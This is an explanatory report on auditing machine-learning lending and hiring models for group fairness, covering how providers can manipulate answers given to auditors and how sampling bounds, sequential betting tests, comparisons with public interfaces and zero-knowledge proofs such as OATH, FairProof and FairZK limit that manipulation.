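Even if the provider answered every audit question honestly, it could change its model the next day. It would have to keep those answers the same, because the auditor could ask the questions again, but it could change its decisions about anyone the auditor hadn't asked about.

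Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues examined how far the gap could then move in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, a 2024 paper. Without an audit, the gap can be anywhere from 1 in favour of group A to 1 in favour of group B, a range of 2. If the model is flexible enough to produce any set of answers, an audit narrows this range to

2 − (share of group A audited + share of group B audited)

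How far an audit can narrow the range depends only on the number of people audited in each group. Choosing the questions cleverly, or adapting them to earlier answers, therefore does no better than random sampling with the same numbers from each group.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how large a gap the provider could still create. Suppose there are 500 people in each group and the model accepts half of each, so the gap is zero. To favour group A as much as possible, the provider would later accept the 250 people in A whom it had refused and refuse the 250 in B whom it had accepted. That makes 500 decisions to change. If the auditor checks 100 of exactly those cases, 400 remain, and each moves the gap by 1/500:

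(500 − 100)/500 = 0.8

If the auditor split its checks evenly between the groups, the provider could end up accepting 90% of group A and 10% of group B.

Choosing cases this way would guard against only one kind of discrimination. All the checked people in A were refused and all those in B were accepted, so the provider could still refuse everyone in A and accept everyone in B, a gap of 1.0. The two gaps add up to 1.8, which is the range in the 2024 formula when the auditor checks a tenth of each group. The sample would also show a very large gap in a model that has none.

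If an auditor takes an ordinary sample of 50 people from each group and half of each sample was accepted, the later gap could still be as large as 90 percentage points in either direction. Verma and colleagues get about the same figure for balanced, representative audits. To guarantee a later gap of at most 5 percentage points, the auditor would have to check 950 of the 1,000 people.

### How realistic is the worst case?

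A lender that accepted 90% of one group and 10% of the other would turn away many good customers, and somebody would probably notice. Most real models also can't produce arbitrary answers. Verma and colleagues searched for the most biased logistic regression model or small neural network that still matched the audited answers, and found gaps well below their theoretical bound. With data on criminal defendants, the logistic regression model could change very little after about 50 checks.

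Godinot and colleagues (2024) also found that, on their two larger datasets, the models with the best predictions were easy to audit with a random tenth of the data. But a provider could choose a version of the same kind of model that was much harder to audit, usually losing less than 1% in accuracy.

An auditor can rely on a model's limits only if the model makes all the decisions. A provider can add rules that override the model in particular cases, or replace it with a different kind of model. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026), which studies such replacements, describes auditing an infinite class of possible models as generally intractable. A certificate that covers future decisions therefore also needs a basis beyond the audited answers, such as a duty to report changes to the system.

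### Prior knowledge and repeated audits

An auditor with its own labelled data can check whether the provider's answers are plausible. In 2025 experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor suspected manipulation if too many answers disagreed with the known outcomes. The auditor must keep these data private, because a provider who knew them could give answers that looked both fair and plausible.

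The experiments used employment records and photographs of celebrities, with audits of 100 to 5,000 questions. A provider could often hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the task was to recognise smiling, the gap the provider could hide shrank to zero as the auditor asked more questions. In the other three cases, the provider could still hide some of the gap however many questions the auditor asked. The models got roughly 10% to 20% of answers wrong even without manipulation, so a moderate number of altered answers didn't stand out.

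Repeating the audit with new questions limits how long a changed model can go unnoticed. But an auditor who runs an ordinary test every month, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance of wrongly accusing a fair provider at least once in a year.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*. The auditor starts with an imaginary €1 and bets on each new batch of decisions that the system is unfair. The bets are set up so that, if the system is fair, the auditor can't expect to make money and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20. The auditor can therefore check the balance after every batch and raise the alarm at €20. The method also works if the model changes during the audit. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) applies sequential testing to an audit that reveals one case at a time,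 aiming to reach a reliable verdict in as few queries as possible.

Several auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) proposes that organisations such as hospitals and employers send their own cases to a language model over many rounds and share only the counts. It assumes that the provider can't distinguish these queries from ordinary use. This gives broader coverage, but an auditor working for the provider could invent its counts. In a simulation of a single-round audit with 20 honest auditors, two dishonest ones could make a gap of 23 points look acceptable. Biswas and colleagues therefore give less weight to auditors whose counts don't fit their own earlier reports. With this defence, very unfair and moderately unfair models never passed, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest.

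### Comparison with what real users get

The most direct way to find out whether a provider treats auditors differently is to compare the answers it gives them with those it gives ordinary users. *On the relevance of APIs facing fairwashed audits* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) likens auditors who do this to mystery shoppers. Its revised version, *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, reports that researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies aren't necessarily deliberate, but auditors using only the official interface would not have found them.

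In another simulation, a provider's income model gave women a favourable prediction only 24% as often as men. The provider changed enough of its answers to the auditor to raise this ratio above 80%. More queries to the audit interface would not have exposed the changes, because the altered answers were consistent with a fair model.

The auditor therefore compared some of the answers with the public interface, where it had to infer people's sex from their first names. It guessed correctly 94.2% of the time. Even with an honest provider, wrong guesses would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor would become suspicious only if it found more than about 12. It detected the manipulation 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, and every time when it used about 340.

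The auditor has to get the error rate of its guesses from an independent source, such as a census. If the provider supplied that figure, it could pass off altered answers as wrong guesses. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also recommend that regulations guarantee auditors access to the interface that the public uses, not just a special one for audits.

This method requires someone outside the company to see the decisions. That would be difficult with Workday's hiring tools, because applicants never see the ratings, but easier with a lender, which has to tell applicants whether it has approved them. A regulator could ask loan applicants for their decision letters and include the same applications in the audit as check queries.

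## Cryptographic proofs that a hidden model meets a fairness test

Cryptography may let a lender show that it treats auditors and customers alike without publishing its model, which most lenders want to keep secret. The lender proves to a regulator that its model has a stated property, such as similar approval rates for two groups, without revealing the model. It can also prove that the same model made its customers' decisions, which private retrieval of answers cannot show. Godinot and colleagues prefer private retrieval because cryptographic proofs need the provider's active cooperation and can take a lot of computing.

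### One loan decision in three envelopes

Kroll and colleagues described the basic design in *Accountable Algorithms*. The design relies on commitments, which are short codes that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the code, and the lender can't later produce a different file that matches the code.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and publishes commitments to its model, her application and the refusal. If she sues, a court can order the lender to open the commitments and rerun the model on her application. But the lender might have committed to meaningless data, or might refuse to open the commitments, and nobody would know until the court case.

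A zero-knowledge proof solves this problem by showing that the committed model, applied to the committed application, gives the committed decision, without revealing anything else about any of them. An honest lender can always produce a valid proof, but a lender making a false claim has only a negligible chance of producing one. If all applicants' proofs refer to the same model commitment, the applicants know that the lender used one model for everyone. The lender could also prove that an applicant's credit score would have been the same if she were a man.

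### Certifying real decisions

*Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) uses a system called OATH to apply these tools to the decisions that real customers receive. An earlier version of the paper, *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024), gives a full account of the steps and the computing resources they require.

Before launch, the lender trains its model however it likes, then chooses a score threshold for each group so that approval rates on its own calibration data differ by no more than the regulator allows. It commits to the model, the thresholds and the data, and proves that the gap is within that limit. Because the lender could have picked data that made the gap look small, this proof is weak evidence about real applicants.

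An applicant signs her application, and the lender signs its decision. She then sends the auditor a commitment to both, which reveals nothing about their contents. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who is lying.

At the audit, the lender commits to a full list of applications and decisions, and proves that the groups' approval rates are close enough. The auditor still has to check that the list is genuine, so it draws a random sample of records from each group. For each sampled record, the lender proves that the committed model gives the listed decision and that the record matches the commitment the applicant sent.

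### Counting approvals without seeing them

The auditor can check a total without seeing the numbers that go into it. Suppose the lender made three decisions, 1, 0 and 1, where 1 is an approval. The auditor holds one secret number for the whole audit (37) and another for each decision (12, 80 and 45). A setup procedure gives the lender a tag for each decision, equal to that decision's secret number, plus 37 if the decision was an approval. The procedure doesn't reveal the secret numbers to the lender or the decisions to the auditor.

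The tags are 49, 80 and 82. The lender says it approved two people and sends the sum of its tags, 211. The auditor adds its own numbers, 12 + 80 + 45 + 2 × 37, and also gets 211. To claim three approvals, the lender would have to send 248, which it can't calculate without knowing the 37.

Real systems use much larger numbers, so a guess has almost no chance of being right. OATH also hides the number of approvals and proves only that the gap is within the limit, although the auditor learns how many people from each group applied. Adding hidden numbers requires no messages between the two sides, but multiplying them takes an extra exchange (Rathi, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Online Fairness*, 2026). Neural networks multiply millions of numbers, which is partly why proofs about them are slow.

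### Catching a false list

To shift the measured gap by ε, the lender has to falsify at least a share ε/2 of the decisions in one of the groups. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, then

chance of detection ≥ 1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Suppose the true gap is 10 points and the regulator tolerates 5. The lender must falsify at least 2.5% of one group's decisions, and an auditor who samples 200 decisions from each group would catch this at least 99.4% of the time. In an ordinary audit of 400 queries, an auditor using 50 check queries would catch a lender hiding the same gap only 64% of the time. OATH does better because its proof shows what the model would have answered, so the auditor doesn't need to know any answers in advance.

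With a sample of 3,800 records from each group, a lender that shifts the gap by 1 point escapes detection about five times in a billion. (The 2024 paper in one place gives this figure for ν = 1,000, but its formula gives about 0.7% for that value.) The required sample doesn't grow with the number of applicants. The gap has no sampling error, because the lender counts every decision on the list.

Franzese and colleagues ran the system on a laptop. The exchange with an applicant took about a quarter of a second and added little data, mainly signatures and a short code. For a simple logistic regression model, an audit with 7,600 checks took about 83 minutes, most of it spent matching records to applicants' commitments.

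For a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, certifying a million decisions would take an estimated 115 days of computing, compared with 17 years if the lender proved each decision separately. More than half of the 115 days seems to go on the calibration data, since the estimate assumes 10,358 calibration cases at about 535 seconds each. A lender could probably save a lot of time by using fewer calibration cases.

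### Proofs about one person, and about training

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each applicant a personal certificate instead. Suppose a model approves men who earn more than £28,000 and women who earn more than £30,000. A woman earning £35,000 can get a certificate of just under £5,000, which means that any man or woman whose income is within that distance of hers gets the same decision. A woman earning £29,000 can't get one, because the model would approve a man with the same income. The real certificate uses a combined distance across all the inputs that aren't protected characteristics.

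On a standard set of German credit data, a certificate took 1.17 minutes on average to produce and was 43.5 KB. The method works only for small networks, because proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Certified but Private* (2026). The method is also aimed at direct discrimination and treats a difference in postcode as an ordinary difference between two applicants, so the lender with two districts could still issue good certificates.

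Rathi and colleagues add tests of individual fairness to OATH. One compares every pair of similar applicants, but a million applicants make about 500 billion pairs. Another is a paired test on hidden data. It reruns each application with the protected characteristic reversed, so it needs only one extra run per applicant. The auditor learns only whether everyone passed, so an applicant who was treated differently wouldn't find out from the result.

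Confidential-PROFITT, a system by Shamsabadi and colleagues (2023), lets a provider prove that it trained a decision tree or a set of trees using a particular fairness rule. Franzese and colleagues object that a dishonest provider could construct an easy dataset on which the model looks fair. *ZKBoost* (2026) offers proofs of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Such a proof shows that the provider has a dataset from which the training procedure produces the committed model, but not that the dataset is accurate or that the target was sensible. The developers of the hospital risk score could have given a valid proof of training for a model that predicted cost instead of need.

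### Larger models and real mortgage data

The provider can also prove a limit on the gap without running the model on anyone. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) starts with aggregate facts about two groups, such as the difference in their average incomes, then uses the weights to calculate how much the network could magnify those differences. The proof took 343 seconds for a network with 47 million parameters.

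That is much faster than OATH, but the 343 seconds don't include proving that any customer's decision came from this network. Also, the limit applies to average scores, which can hide a difference in approval rates. If everyone in group A scores 70%, while half of group B scores 50% and half scores 90%, the averages are equal. A threshold of 75% would approve half of group B and nobody in group A.

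*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) certifies a model before launch, on test data that neither side can manipulate. For an XGBoost model with 100 small trees and 10,000 test cases, the proof took 42 seconds to produce and 2 seconds to check. *ZK-SR117* (2026) split 32,768 real US mortgage applications from 2022 into 32 batches and proved the gap in each batch in under 4 seconds. The combined figure was within 0.3 percentage points of the true gap in the held-out data. The paper also proposes proofs of calibration, robustness and drift but does not include tests of them.

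Proofs for the large language models that screen résumés are still slow to produce. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove one answer from a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 7,600 checks would take 79 days. Newer systems may be faster. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable launched one in August 2026 that handles up to about 16,000 tokens (pieces of text), enough for most résumés. Such a proof shows only that the model computed its answer correctly, so a fairness test would have to be added.

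### When the regulator can open the model

If a lender lets the regulator inspect its model, the regulator can use formal verification instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Formal verification uses logic to prove that software has a property for every possible input. Kroll and colleagues note that researchers have verified entire operating systems this way.

Verifying that a program never reads the ethnicity field is fairly easy. Neural networks are harder to verify because a common type divides all possible applicants into regions and applies a different simple formula in each, so a verifier may have to check every region. Each region corresponds to a combination of hidden neurons being on or off, so there can be up to 1,024 regions with 10 neurons and about 10³⁰ with 100. FairProof reduces the work by starting from one applicant and searching outwards for the nearest point where the decision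 might change.

Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, prove that checking a system for discrimination is hard in general, even if the regulator can run the software freely. They call a bank's system fair if changing a protected characteristic never changes the decision while the "allowed" inputs are held fixed. Allowed inputs are those, such as salary, that the bank may use despite their link to sex or race. Deciding whether a system is fair in this sense is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that a system is unfair, but no known fast method can always rule out counterexamples.

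The proof starts with any logical formula that has yes-or-no inputs and builds a loan system around it. In effect, the system approves every man, but approves a woman only if the formula is true for her inputs. The system is fair only if the formula is true for every combination of inputs. A fast test for fairness would therefore also be a fast way to check whether any given formula is always true, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

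Chockler and Halpern still expect regulators to be able to check such systems, because the check has to cover only people who actually apply. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has about 10³⁰¹ possible applicants, but a bank may have 10,000 real ones. With two sexes and seven ethnic groups, the regulator would need to run the system 14 times for each real applicant, or 140,000 times in all.

This is a good answer for past applicants, but it gives up a guarantee that covers every input, so the regulator has to repeat the check as new people apply, as Chockler and Halpern recommend. They are less sure that the regulator can find proxies, because the bank may have a better machine learning program.

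### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof can show that a system meets its specification, but not that the specification is lawful. OATH can narrow the gap in approval rates by giving each group its own threshold, which may itself be direct discrimination. Equal approval rates also don't guarantee fair treatment. In an example from Rathi and colleagues, a lender approves the most creditworthy members of one group and the least creditworthy of another. If a gap remains, no proof can establish whether the lender has a good enough justification for it.

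Chockler and Halpern's definition can also give a strange result. In one of their examples, women have low salaries and low impulsivity, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody. The strange result arises when the regulator makes salary an allowed input and tests a woman's application.

| | Salary | Impulsivity | Decision |
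|---|---|---|---|
| Her own application | Low | Low | Approved |
| Changed to a man, salary free to change | High | High | Approved |
| Changed to a man, salary held fixed | Low | High | Refused |

The bank fails the test in the last row, although it has never refused anyone.

The proof also takes the inputs and group labels as given. Chockler and Halpern describe a bank that converts salaries into its own units and uses the last digit to record sex, so that 87,325 becomes 87,320 for a man and 87,321 for a woman. The bank could then base its decisions on sex while appearing to use only salary. A regulator would have to check how the bank calculates each input. If a lender estimates race from surnames, the proof will give an exact gap between groups, but some people will be in the wrong group.

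Some decisions may never pass through the committed model. A lender could turn people away by phone, or let staff overrule the model without recording that they did. OATH covers only applicants who send their commitments to the auditor. If they do so through the lender's website, an independent party should check the site's software.

A lender could also invent applicants. Suppose it approves 550 of 1,000 people in group A and 450 of 1,000 in group B. If it adds 100 fictitious applicants to group B, with profiles the model approves, group B's rate rises to 550/1,100, or 50%, and the gap halves. Every proof would still be valid. Franzese and colleagues rule this out by assuming that someone has checked applicants' identities and that the lender, the auditor and the applicants don't collude.

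The population can also change while the model stays the same. The lender with two districts has a gap of 10 points when three quarters of group A live in North and three quarters of group B live in South. If those shares rise to 90%, the gap grows to 16 points. OATH would detect the increase at the next audit, after the lender had refused people. A certificate issued before launch would not reveal the increase, so the regulator would have to decide how soon the certificate expires.
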